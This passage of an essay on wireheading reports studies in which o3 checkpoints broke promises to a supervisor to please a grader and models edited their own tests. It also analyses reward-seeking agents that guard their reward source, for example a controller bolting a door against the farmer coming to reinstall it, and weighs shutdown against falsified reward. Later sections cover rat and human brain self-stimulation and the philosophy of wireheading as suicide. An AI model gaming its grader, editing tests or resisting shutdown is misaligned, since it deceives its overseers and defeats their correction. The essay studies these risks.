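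To check the method, the researchers first trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders, and measured which party each model sided with. The method identified the right party in most tests, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had also leaned towards the grader, and the training had moved it towards users.

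Across four checkpoints of o3, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. In the researchers' next test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish its coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
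|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leaders as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It kept its word because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that the company's leaders cared more about finishing the task.

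The same method gave a strong result for one of Redwood's two models that edited their tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version that had learned to edit tests. For the other model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that at least the first model had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

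This is the best evidence so far that training can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It comes from one training run of one family of models, before any safety training, and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

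According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards add evidence from inside the models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that it was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

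None of this makes the late o3 checkpoint a reward optimiser by Turner's standard. It broke its promise in order to complete the task, so it wasn't choosing reward over the task. The experiment also gave it no opportunity to take over the reward signal. But the results are evidence against the claim that trained models would be indifferent to reward, which some readers may have taken Turner to have shown.

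*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* proposes another distinction, between "flexible reward-pursuit" and "reward-instilled reflexes". Its author accepts that models adapt to their beliefs about graders, but thinks much of their bad behaviour in ordinary use is leftover habit. For example, a model may keep overstating its success after a user has made clear that this annoys him, whereas a model trying to please him would stop.

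Olds's rat stopped pressing the lever soon after he switched off the current. An experimenter can apply the same test to a model by removing the reward for a behaviour and making sure the model knows. If the behaviour stops, the model was probably pursuing the reward. If it continues unchanged, the behaviour is more likely a habit. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, so its promise-breaking was not just a habit.

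A model may pursue reward for its own sake, or only to keep its developers from retraining it. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one commenter argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not expose itself by cheating so openly on a simple test. Another participant replies that before safety training the model had little reason to expect bad consequences from cheating, and that nobody can currently tell the two motives apart in this model.

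The answer would affect whether wireheading counts as a failure. A model that raises its score to protect some other goal may have failed its designers, but it hasn't failed by its own standard, because the higher score serves that goal.

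## Whether a wireheaded agent keeps itself alive

People often describe wireheading as self-destruction. Taken literally, this would mean that a wireheaded agent stops functioning because it starves or lets somebody switch it off. The usual evidence is the story that Olds's rats pressed a lever for brain stimulation until they starved. Rats have given up food for stimulation, but whether they do depends on how the experimenters arrange their meals.

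### Do the rats starve?

In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) let hungry rats press levers for food or for electrical brain stimulation during their only chance to eat each day. Shizgal, in *On the neural computation of utility*, cites the experiment as evidence that rats will give up that chance to keep stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, an area involved in feeding.

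*Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation* (Valenstein and Beer, 1964) describes a rat that could stimulate its own brain at any time for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in all. It can't have gone without water for that long, so it must have drunk, and it almost certainly ate as well. The experimenters ended the test, and nothing in the rat's daily record suggested that it would have stopped pressing. This was only one animal, but it shows that a rat can press almost constantly for weeks without dying.

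Researchers disagreed about why other rats gave up their food. One theory was that the current imitated the nerve signals that normally follow a meal, so the rats no longer felt hungry. Routtenberg and his co-workers suggested that the current changed the rats' temperature and glucose levels and made them more active, which could reduce how much they ate. In both theories, the current itself suppresses eating. Another explanation is that the rats were still hungry but preferred the current.

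Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, distinguished between these possibilities. They kept 16 rats without water for 23½ hours a day and trained them to press a lever for it in the remaining half hour. For four days they also switched on a second lever, on the opposite wall, that delivered a 0.3-second burst of current. They taped the timing of each rat's bursts, and later disconnected the second lever and played the tapes back, so each rat received its own earlier pattern of current without pressing a lever for it. After a two-week break they repeated the procedure with food.

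When both levers worked, eight rats almost completely gave up water and, later, food. But when they received the current without pressing a lever, it didn't significantly reduce how much they ate or drank. An experiment with eight rats could have missed a small loss of appetite, but a small loss wouldn't explain why they had nearly stopped eating.

All eight of these rats had the electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres central to reward, or in the nearby ventral tegmental area. They had also pressed faster for current before they were given the choice. The other eight had electrodes elsewhere and kept eating and drinking. Rossi and Stutz concluded that a strong enough current is simply more rewarding than food and water, though they couldn't separate the effect of the reward's strength from that of the electrode's position.

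The rats therefore neglected food because they chose the current over it, and only when the current was strong. The schedule alone doesn't explain the result, because other rats found time for both in a half-hour session.

Food is at a disadvantage in this competition because eating makes a rat less hungry. According to Shizgal, recent stimulation doesn't make further stimulation less rewarding in the same way. It can even strengthen the preference for stimulation. In two experiments, thirsty rats chose stimulation over water shortly after receiving a burst of it, but chose water when the experimenters left out the burst.

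Rats also protect their food supply when they have to earn everything they eat. Shizgal describes a 1981 experiment by Hursh and Natelson that raised the number of lever presses rats needed to get food or brain stimulation. The rats pressed more to keep eating about as much as before, but took much less stimulation. It is therefore misleading to say that rats in general prefer brain stimulation to staying alive.

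### Human patients

Heath (1963), in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, studied two patients who could stimulate their own brains and sometimes did so at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Frequent self-stimulation is therefore poor evidence of bliss in people, and perhaps in rats. This finding doesn't show whether people who can stimulate their own brains will neglect themselves.

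*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a later and more informative case, that of a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The thalamus lies deep in the brain and relays signals from the senses. She discovered that the electrode also gave her erotic sensations.

Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case history of a woman with a brain implant who, at her worst, stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She sometimes begged someone to limit her access, but she always demanded the stimulator back soon afterwards. By the last two years of the report, she was having frequent anxiety attacks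 and had become almost completely inactive.

This woman's meals weren't limited to half an hour a day, so an artificial schedule can't explain her neglect. Stimulating herself took time she could have spent on other things, and her requests for help suggest that she didn't fully endorse what she was doing. But she survived at least two years of compulsive use. She also drank far too much water at times, unlike the thirsty rats, which drank too little.

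Her case shows that stimulation can badly damage a person's life without ending it. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how she would have managed without other people around.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

A rat or a patient still gets hungry while electrically stimulating the brain. An artificial agent doesn't get hungry, so whether it keeps itself running depends on what its objective measures and how it plans.

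Ring and Orseau studied agents with delusion boxes. They made these agents mortal by placing each agent's code in the environment, which can read and overwrite it. If the code changes, the agent may no longer be able to pursue its utility function.

For comparison, they define a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They then consider a reward-seeking agent in a simplified world. The only program that can replace the agent is a "simpleton", which repeats the same action forever and sets the box to output 0. The box can alter the agent's reward without hiding the agent's other observations.

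While its code is intact, the reward-seeking agent sets the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step. If the simpleton replaces the agent, the reward falls to 0. An agent whose code survives for 80 of the next 100 steps collects a reward of 80, which is also the survival agent's score. Both agents rank every plan the same way, so they behave identically.

A wireheaded tank controller in this position would ignore the water but watch closely for any sign that the farmer was coming to reinstall its software.

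Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect learning agents to end up behaving similarly. For the other agents that use the box, the conclusion is less exact:

- The goal-seeking agent might find a safe place before using the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. If that is difficult, it might pursue its goal in the world instead.
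- The prediction-seeking agent may need to see the world to avoid danger, which it can't do while it uses the box.

The knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to stay alive, since it can't learn much after losing its intelligence. But survival alone doesn't satisfy it, because it still needs new observations.

The claim that the reward-seeking agent acts only to survive depends on what happens after its code changes. Suppose the replacement program is just as stupid as the simpleton but keeps the box's output at 1. The survival agent would still resist the change, but the reward-seeking agent would have no reason to, because the reward would keep arriving. It protects the source of the reward, and protects its own code only if the reward depends on that code.

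### Guarding the reward or sitting idle

A wireheaded machine could also sit idle until somebody unplugs it. The agent in Aslanides's demonstration seemed to do this after it reached the self-modification tile, though it could still plan. It was idle only because nothing in its grid could interrupt the reward. If its designer had added a pit that cut off the reward, the same agent would have had a reason to avoid it.

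Whether an agent defends itself can depend on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a wireheaded controller receives a reward of 1 at every step. The farmer will remove it after nine more steps unless it bolts the shed door now. To bolt the door, it must leave the delusion box for one step and receive a reward of 0 for that step.

If the controller counts only the next five steps, doing nothing is worth 5 and bolting the door is worth 4, so it does nothing. If it counts the next 100 steps, doing nothing is worth 9 and bolting the door is worth 99. The controller bolts the door whenever it counts more than the next ten steps.

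A short horizon may only delay this behaviour. If the controller always counts the next five steps and can bolt the door at any time, it will do so once the farmer is three steps away, because bolting is then worth 4 and doing nothing is worth 3.

Discounting has a similar effect. If the controller counts all future steps but gives each one *γ* times the weight of the step before, the two choices are worth

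- doing nothing: 1 + *γ* + … + *γ*⁸ = (1 − *γ*⁹)/(1 − *γ*)
- bolting the door now: *γ* + *γ*² + … = *γ*/(1 − *γ*).

Bolting is better when *γ* + *γ*⁹ > 1, which requires *γ* above about 0.82, so a controller with *γ* = 0.9 bolts the door and one with *γ* = 0.5 doesn't. The agent Cohen and colleagues describe, which keeps spending energy to protect its reward, therefore needs to give the distant future enough weight.

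The way the agent wireheads also matters, because it may destroy the agent's reason to plan or its ability to plan.

| Condition after wireheading | Does it have a reason to prevent its destruction? | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Collects falsified reward and gives the distant future enough weight | Yes | Guards the source of the reward |
| Collects falsified reward but looks only a few steps ahead | Only if the danger is close | Ignores distant threats |
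| Has rewritten its utility function to score every outcome at the maximum | No, because destruction also scores the maximum | Any action is as good as another |
| Has overwritten the program that compares actions | It can no longer act on one | Repeats whatever remains, or stops |

A system that has only learned a habit may behave like the last machine. For example, a language model that learned to give itself high grades might keep doing so without predicting that somebody could remove the grading channel. In that case, it would do nothing to protect the channel.

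### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent's death without adding anything to AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent. Some programs that AIXI considers as possible environments stop producing observations, and no general method can identify them all in advance. As a result, the probabilities it assigns to its next observation may add up to less than 1.

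If the agent has history *h* and takes action *a*, the missing probability is

*L*(*h*, *a*) = 1 − Σₑ *P*(*e* | *h*, *a*),

where *e* is the next observation together with its reward. Suppose a controller gives a reading of 60 a probability of 0.6 and a reading of 70 a probability of 0.3, and assigns no probability to any other reading. The missing probability is then 0.1.

Martin and colleagues interpret this as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. Death means that the agent receives no further observations, and because it needs an observation before it can choose another action, it never acts again.

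The agent values an action by multiplying the value of each possible observation by its probability and adding the results. The missing 0.1 of probability contributes nothing to the sum, so the agent treats death as worth 0. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent behaves exactly as it would in a world where death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0. It can therefore take death into account even if nobody has programmed it with a concept of death.

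Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a simple example. At each step an agent can take a safe reward of 1, or try for a reward of 2 with an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Suppose the first step counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, while always trying for the larger reward is worth

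2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The agent plays safe because a dead agent collects nothing more.

Surviving also lowers the agent's estimate of the danger. Suppose it gives equal probability to a safe world and to one that carries a 10 per cent chance of death at every step. In the dangerous world, its chance of surviving 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If it survives that long, it therefore lowers its probability for the dangerous world from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent. It will do this even if the world is dangerous, since it can never observe its own death.

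Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death eventually falls to zero on the course of action it follows, though it may still believe that acting differently would kill it. For example, an agent that has always kept away from a cliff has no evidence that it could survive a jump. A wireheaded agent that has survived many real dangers might therefore stop guarding against them but still avoid dangers it has never faced.

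### Subtracting one from every reward

Normally, adding the same number to every reward doesn't affect which plan an agent prefers, because every plan gains the same amount. But if death always has a value of 0, subtracting 1 from every reward makes continued life worth less without changing the value of death, so the agent's preference between them can change.

Suppose each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, so a constant reward totals ten times its per-step value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the controller gets 0.6 per step for honest work and 1 for perfect wireheading. On a scale from −1 to 0, these rewards become −0.4 and 0.

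| Choice | Total value with rewards from 0 to 1 | Total value with rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work forever | 6 | −4 |
| Perfect wireheading forever | 10 | 0 |
| Immediate death | 0 | 0 |

On the scale from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome, and a wireheaded controller loses more by dying (10) than an honest one does (6). On the scale from −1 to 0, wireheading and death are equally good, and both are better than honest work. An agent on this scale that has already wireheaded itself perfectly therefore has no reason to resist destruction or to seek it.

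Wireheading ties with death only if it is immediate and permanent and involves no loss of reward. If the controller has to do one step of ordinary work at −0.4 before it can falsify its reward, wireheading has a value of −0.4 and death is better. Death is also better if there is any chance that the falsified reward will later drop below 0. Wireheading can't beat death unless the delusion box can give rewards above the top of the scale.

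Martin and colleagues prove two results for a version of AIXI that knows its true environment. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids any action that means certain, immediate death, provided some other action has a value above 0. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Neither result covers the tie between perfect wireheading and death, because that tie requires a reward of exactly 0 while the other rewards are negative.

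They suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safety measure. An agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do that instead of becoming more powerful. Wireheading could defeat this plan, because an agent that could falsify its reward perfectly might choose that instead of death, since both would be worth 0. A designer could break the tie by making the highest possible reward −0.1, so that permanent wireheading would be worth −1 and death would still be worth 0.

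This wouldn't make the agent safe. It might destroy itself long before it became dangerous, but it might also cause serious damage in the process. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk and that giving it a safe way to die would be difficult. They also caution that agents people can build may behave differently from AIXI.

### Is missing probability really a chance of death?

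The link between wireheading and death also depends on interpreting the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it generally matches a real chance of dying, although Hutter also co-wrote the 2016 paper. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor model of a world that continues, in which case the missing probability could represent ignorance about what happens next.

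One way to handle this ignorance is to consider every way of distributing the missing probability among possible futures and judge each action by the worst case. When rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst future is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death, so the agent behaves as before.

On the scale from −1 to 0, the worst future has a reward of −1 forever. With the example's discounting, an action that leaves all the probability missing is now worth −10, compared with −4 for honest work. The agent therefore avoids this action, which it would have chosen if it had treated the missing probability as death. Perfect wireheading is still worth 0, so the two no longer tie.

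Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst. Another method is to ignore programs that have stopped making predictions and scale up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The agent would then give no weight to the possibility of its observations ending, even if somebody was about to switch it off.

Designers can avoid relying on any of these interpretations by including shutdown in the agent's model as a state with its own reward. On the scale from −1 to 0, if they give that state a reward of −1 at every step, shutdown is worth −10 and the agent tries to avoid it. If they set the reward to 0, shutdown again has the same value as perfect wireheading.

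## Whether losing one's goals or contact with reality is a kind of suicide

Some writers describe falsifying one's own reward or entering Nozick's tank as suicide, even though neither has to cause death in the ordinary sense. A controller that falsifies its reward may guard its code for years, and a customer in the tank can stay in perfect health. But these writers think that whatever stays alive is no longer the person or agent that made the choice. They have three arguments, which apply to different cases.

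### Three arguments

Nozick's argument is about character. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the 1974 book that introduced the experience machine, Nozick calls someone floating in the tank "an indeterminate blob". He doesn't just mean that outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the person is brave or kind. He means that "there's no way he is", and he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". With a missing step filled in, the argument is:

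1. Someone who has been in the tank for a long time has no particular character.
2. A person must have some particular character to exist.
3. The person who plugged in therefore no longer exists, although his body does.
4. He caused this himself by plugging in.

Nozick doesn't state the second premise, and his phrase "a kind of" suggests that he may not have meant anything so strong. New Statesman (2025) quotes the philosopher Roger Crisp, who takes Nozick's view to be that a good life requires contact with reality. On that reading, the customer is still alive, but his life is much worse than he believes.

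Another argument is about goals. *Complete Wire Heading as Suicide and other things*, a post on LessWrong, defines "full" wireheading as a change that deletes all or most of a person's earlier utility function and that the person wouldn't want to reverse afterwards. Its reasoning is roughly this:

1. Full wireheading removes most of what a person wanted.
2. What remains is mainly a desire to keep a few brain regions active, which leaves him about as limited as an infant.
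3. Losing that much of oneself amounts to death, or at least to a severe loss of intelligence.
4. Someone who chooses full wireheading therefore chooses something like suicide or a lobotomy.

The post concludes that our moral view of suicide or lobotomy should settle our view of full wireheading. But comparing wireheading to suicide can lead to a different verdict than comparing it to lobotomy. A man might believe he has a right to end his life but no right to turn himself into someone his family must look after for forty years. The post limits its claim to present human brains and crude technology, and acknowledges that its definition is weak and that there is very little data.

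The last argument follows from the 2012 definition of wireheading, which treats agency as a matter of degree:

1. A system has more agency the better its model fits the world and the better it scores outcomes.
2. In a false world, an agent's model no longer fits reality.
3. An agent that enters a false world therefore loses much of its agency.
4. An agent that has lost nearly all its agency has nearly ceased to exist as an agent.

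This way of measuring agency doesn't depend on what a system can physically do. A customer who remembered that he was in a tank would keep most of his agency, even though he could do nothing outside the tank. The ordinary customer loses agency because he believes the false world is real. The argument doesn't apply to a reward-seeking agent whose delusion box alters only its reward, because that agent still sees the rest of the world accurately.

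The fourth premise is the weakest. Nozick's deceived family man has less agency than he would have if he knew the truth, but he isn't gradually dying. Delusion resembles death only if the system is so badly deluded that it no longer compares actions.

### Eurisko's idle nights

Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for making discoveries, is the one real machine whose designer reportedly described it as killing itself. In his 1983 article *EURISKO*, Lenat explains that he let the program run all night and went through the results each morning, removing rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. Yampolskiy quotes a passage in which Lenat describes finding the program "dead" in the morning and says it had decided that "the best thing to do was to commit suicide and shut itself off".

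Eurisko had changed its own standards so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries. Searching for discoveries nearly always led to some errors. In elementary mathematics, for example, the program spent about a quarter of its time generating awful concepts. Doing nothing led to no errors, so it did nothing for the rest of the night.

Yampolskiy credits this passage to the 1983 article, but it doesn't appear there or in Johnson's magazine-style report, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), which describes the same overnight runs. The story is plausible, since both the article and the report describe similar faults, but the quotation's origin is uncertain.

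The search for discoveries ended on those nights. It is less clear whether the program shut itself off or kept running without doing anything. In either case, its code, its concepts and most of its rules remained in the computer. Lenat says this happened often, so he must have got the program working again each time.

Even the old goal partly survived. According to Lenat, the new rules gave avoiding errors as much value as making discoveries, so discoveries still counted. Eurisko had gained a second goal that was much easier to reach, because it could avoid errors by doing nothing.

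Another of Eurisko's faults was closer to literal self-destruction. In what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", the program produced a rule that all machine-written rules were terrible and should be deleted. One of the first rules it deleted was this one, which solved the problem. The rule caused its own deletion, whereas the idle program could resume work the next day. But hardly anyone would call the deletion a suicide, because a rule has no beliefs about what will happen to it.

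Lenat eventually made a small part of Eurisko's code impossible for the rest of the program to change, because of the rule that had credited itself with other rules' discoveries and reached a rating close to the maximum of 999. As long as the rules could change all of the code, they could also change any safeguard he added. The protected code would also help against the idle nights if it included the standards Eurisko used to evaluate its work.

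### What would have to end

Whether anything died in these cases depends on what a person or an agent is. The simplest account identifies a person with a living body and a software agent with its program. On this account, everyone in the three arguments survives. It is harder to apply to software, because someone has to decide how much the code can change before the agent counts as dead. Ring and Orseau's survival agent scores 0 as soon as its code differs from the original. But if every change counted as death, Eurisko would have died each time it improved one of its rules.

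Another account, which the philosopher Derek Parfit developed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), relies on psychological links such as memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. Parfit distinguishes between *connectedness*, which depends on how many direct links hold between two times, and *continuity*, which requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections. He counts the connection between one day and the next as strong if it includes at least half the number of direct links that nearly everyone has over a day.

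The two can come apart. Suppose a man loses one in a thousand of his psychological links every day and forms new ones in their place. After ten years, the share of the original links that remains is

0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.026,

or less than 3 per cent. He has little direct connection with the man he was, but the chain is unbroken because each day preserves 99.9 per cent of the day before. An electrode that destroyed 60 per cent of his links overnight would break the chain, although it would leave him with far more of his original self than ten ordinary years would.

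Deleting a man's goals need not break his psychological continuity. He might keep his memories, languages, knowledge of engineering and sense of humour, and lose only his interest in using them.

Someone who survives wireheading could still have lost most of what made survival worth wanting. In *What counts as death?*, Karnofsky defends a view he describes as the same basic idea as Parfit's. He says that, in an important sense, a new person replaces him at every moment. He cares about these future people much as he cares about friends, largely because they will continue his projects and relationships. It wouldn't bother him if someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere, because the copy would continue them too. By the same reasoning, he should be very worried by an electrode that left his body untouched but made him indifferent to his projects and the people he loves.

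The third account identifies an agent with its goals. On this account, an agent that replaces its utility function ceases to exist, and a different agent takes over its hardware. This explains why an agent might resist such a change as strongly as it would resist destruction. But two tank controllers built to the same design have the same goal, and the farmer can scrap one and keep the other, so having the same goal can't be enough to make them the same agent.

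| Case | Body or program | Psychological continuity | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer spends years in the tank | Survives | Survives, unless the machine wears away most of his memories and character | Survives, though he no longer achieves his goals |
| An electrode deletes most of a man's goals | Survives | Probably survives, but loses much of what he cared about | Ends |
| An agent comes to have a false picture of the world | Survives | Survives if enough else about it stays the same | Survives |
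| Eurisko starts to value avoiding errors | Survives | Survives, as far as the idea applies to a program | Mostly survives, since discoveries still count |

Only deleting an agent's goals clearly ends anything, and only if the agent is identical to its goals. This view is least convincing for people. If a surgeon's electrode made a woman indifferent to everything except the current, her husband would still be married to her, and he would have every reason to ask the surgeon to undo the operation for *her* sake. The view is more useful for machines. If a designer builds a controller to keep a tank full and it stops pursuing that goal, he has lost what he built it for, even if the rest of its code is unchanged.

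### Belief and intention

A death is not a suicide just because the person caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide* gives the example of someone who drinks hydrochloric acid in the belief that it is lemonade. To exclude such cases, it considers an account with two conditions. A person's behaviour is suicidal if

- the person believed that it, or something it would cause, would bring death sooner, and
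- the person intended to die by it.

The person doesn't have to carry out the act herself. A dying patient who asks someone else for a lethal injection meets both conditions, so it wouldn't matter that a surgeon has to implant the electrode. The person also doesn't have to die, because people can attempt suicide and survive.

Someone who expects bliss from an electrode and expects to remain himself fails the first condition. If the goals account is correct and the operation deletes his goals, he has died by mistake, like the person who drank the acid. Nozick's customer also fails this condition, since he expects to enjoy the next two years. He would probably cancel if Nozick convinced him beforehand that nobody would be there to enjoy them.

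The second condition is harder to apply. When a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, he knows that he will almost certainly die, but many philosophers hold that he intends only to absorb the blast and merely foresees his death. Others reply that accepting his death in the circumstances is enough for intending it. A man who knows that the electrode will erase his old self, and accepts this in exchange for the pleasure, is in much the same position as the soldier.

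Someone else might want the erasure itself, such as a father who has lost his daughter and can't bear to go on loving her. He chooses the electrode to get rid of the person who grieves, and hardly cares about the pleasure. He still has the further aim of relief from suffering, but nearly all suicidal people have a further aim too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people generally choose death as a means to something else. Of all the people who might choose full wireheading, the father comes closest to suicide.

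| Why the person becomes a full wirehead | If it ends him | If he survives it |
|---|---|---|
| He wants pleasure and expects to remain himself | Accidental death | Not suicidal |
| He wants pleasure and accepts that it will end him | Disputed, like the soldier's death | Disputed, for the same reason |
| He wants his old self to end | Suicide | Attempted suicide, if he believed he would die |
| Someone else wires him up against his will | Killing by another person | Assault |

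Coercion seems to affect who is to blame for an act rather than whether the act is suicide. If a spy wireheads himself because his captors are about to torture him, some philosophers would say that he hasn't committed suicide, since his captors forced him into it. But someone who sings under threat is still singing, so it is hard to see why a threat should change what the spy has done.

Eurisko meets neither condition. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that the program represented its own end, and it stayed idle to avoid errors. A more advanced agent could meet both if it modelled itself, identified itself with its utility function and replaced that function in order to stop existing. It would then have done what the grieving father did. But an agent with goals in the world would normally refuse to replace its utility function, as Gandhi would refuse the pill.

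Psychologists often treat suicide as a matter of degree, based on how strongly a person believes, intends and wishes that he will die. Someone who steps into the tank expecting a wonderful time would score very low, however little of his character survived, because the degrees don't measure how much of a person is left afterwards. Treating suicide as a matter of degree in this sense therefore does little to support Nozick's phrase "a kind of suicide".

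The word "suicide" also carries disapproval. Most people readily say that Hitler died by suicide, but they hesitate to say it of Socrates, even though he drank the poison himself. Anyone who calls wireheading suicide may therefore have condemned it before giving an argument. Deciding whether to call the grieving father's choice suicide doesn't settle whether it is wrong, tragic or reasonable.

### People in the tank still think and choose

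Nozick's claim that the customer has no character is hard to reconcile with his own story. When customers come out to pick their next two years of experiences, one might choose writing symphonies and another conquering Asia, and their friends could learn something about each of them from the choice.

As with the novelist, much depends on whether the machine scripts what they do while they are inside. Suppose a man sees a child fall into a river and believes the river is real. If the machine lets him decide and he jumps in, he has shown courage, because he thought he might drown. If the machine also supplies the decision, the jump shows nothing about him, and neither does anything else he seems to do for two years.

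Nozick's argument is strongest for the scripted tank, but even there, a lack of opportunity to show a trait doesn't prove that the trait has gone. A brave woman is still brave when she is asleep or under an anaesthetic, because she would act bravely if she woke up and had to. A customer in the tank might similarly keep a disposition that he never uses. It might fade after decades without use, but we could discover this by taking him out and seeing how he behaved. His character would then be hard to know while he was inside, but Nozick denies that this is the problem.

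### Goals change and wireheads can recover

People's goals often change without anyone dying. A boy who wants to drive trains may grow up to be an accountant, and new parents often find that they care about different things than they did a year before.

Karnofsky would partly accept the comparison with death. He thinks his identity has already changed enough, at least a few times, to count as most of the way to death. If so, the goals argument can be right about wireheading, but wireheading is not a special case, because anyone who lives long enough goes through something similar.

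A defender of the suicide view could reply that ordinary changes happen slowly and for reasons, while the electrode works at once and bypasses reasoning. Speed can't be the whole difference, since a religious conversion may take only an afternoon. But the convert usually still loves his children, remembers why he held his old beliefs and can argue about them. Full wireheading would remove nearly all of a person's concerns together, including any interest in discussing the change. These differences show that the change is large and bypasses reasoning, but the same is true of many brain injuries that people survive.

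The post's condition that the person wouldn't want to reverse the change doesn't make it permanent either, since his friends might disconnect him anyway. If his old goals then returned, it would be more natural to say that he had been alive throughout but unable to care about anything except the current. It would be strange to say that he had died and come back to life. A defender of the goals account could avoid this resurrection by treating the deleted goals as dormant, but then couldn't tell whether a wirehead was dead until everyone had given up trying to restore him.

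Changes meant to be temporary are even less like death. Yampolskiy suggests that people might use short periods of wireheading for rest or training. Someone who did this for an hour a week and then went back to work would interrupt his projects for less time than sleep does.

Evidence from actual brain stimulation also suggests that it overrides goals more than it deletes them. The current alone didn't stop Rossi and Stutz's rats from wanting food. The woman with the thalamic electrode still had at least some of her old concerns when she begged for help, although she couldn't hold on to them for long. Neither case meets the post's definition of full wireheading. A stronger or longer-lasting intervention might, but nobody has demonstrated one that does.

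### Agents that lose no goal

A reward-seeking agent that falsifies its reward keeps the same goal. Its program can also stay the same, and if its box alters only the reward, so can its picture of everything else. None of the three arguments gives a reason to think that this agent has ended, though its designer may have lost a useful machine.

The same agent would come closer to ending itself by rewriting its goals, the method it has least reason to use. If it replaced its utility function with one that gave every outcome the maximum score, it would no longer prefer any outcome to another. On the goals account, that is the end of the agent, even if its hardware keeps running. This is one reason to distinguish signal tampering from goal rewriting when asking about self-destruction, although both produce a perfect score.

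A working electrode takes away nothing that a convinced hedonist cared about. It might still leave her with fewer skills or memories, which could count as a loss on an account based on psychological continuity but not on the goals account.

### Pearce's alternative

The philosopher David Pearce argues that people could have lasting well-being without giving up their other preferences. Most people's moods return to a fairly stable level after good or bad events. Pearce proposes raising that level genetically while keeping the ups and downs that carry information. People would feel very good most of the time and even better when things went well, so they could still tell success from failure.

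Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose a man's feelings range from −5 to 5, and the change replaces each feeling *x* with

7 + 0.4*x*.

His feelings now range from 5 to 9. If visiting a sick friend used to feel like 2 and staying at home like 1, they now feel like 7.8 and 7.4, so the visit still feels better. If he chooses by how good he expects to feel, he will make the same choices as before, including choices between risks, because the new scale preserves the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

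One preference that could change is the one between life and death. If he gives death a score of 0 on both scales, a life that averaged −1 on the old scale was worse than death, but the same life averages 6.6 on the new scale and is better than death. The change would give him a stronger reason to stay alive, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a kind of suicide.

However, the gaps are smaller than before, and a difference of 0.4 might not get him out of his chair as reliably as a difference of 1. He may also have preferences about his own feelings. On the new scale he would feel mildly wonderful at his daughter's funeral, and if he wanted to mourn her, he would have lost something he cared about. Pearce's proposal preserves a person's other preferences only if few of them are about feelings.

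Pearce also defends pleasure that carries no information. Damaged nerves can cause terrible pain that doesn't warn of any injury, and nobody thinks this makes the pain less bad. He asks why pleasure that carries no information should be any less good. This is a strong reply to anyone who says a wirehead's pleasure is worthless. It doesn't help the man who wanted to write a novel, because he can feel real pleasure and still falsely believe he wrote one.

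Yampolskiy quotes an anonymous essay that goes further and suggests that wireheads could be *more* active and productive than other people, since pleasure is closely linked to motivation. He contrasts this with a civilisation that lies in bliss all day while robots feed it, with no art, love or science. The two sides imagine different interventions. Pearce's would leave people with reasons to act, unlike an electrode that made its current the only thing they valued. Nobody has tried Pearce's proposal on a human, so it is unknown how much of a person's other preferences would survive it.
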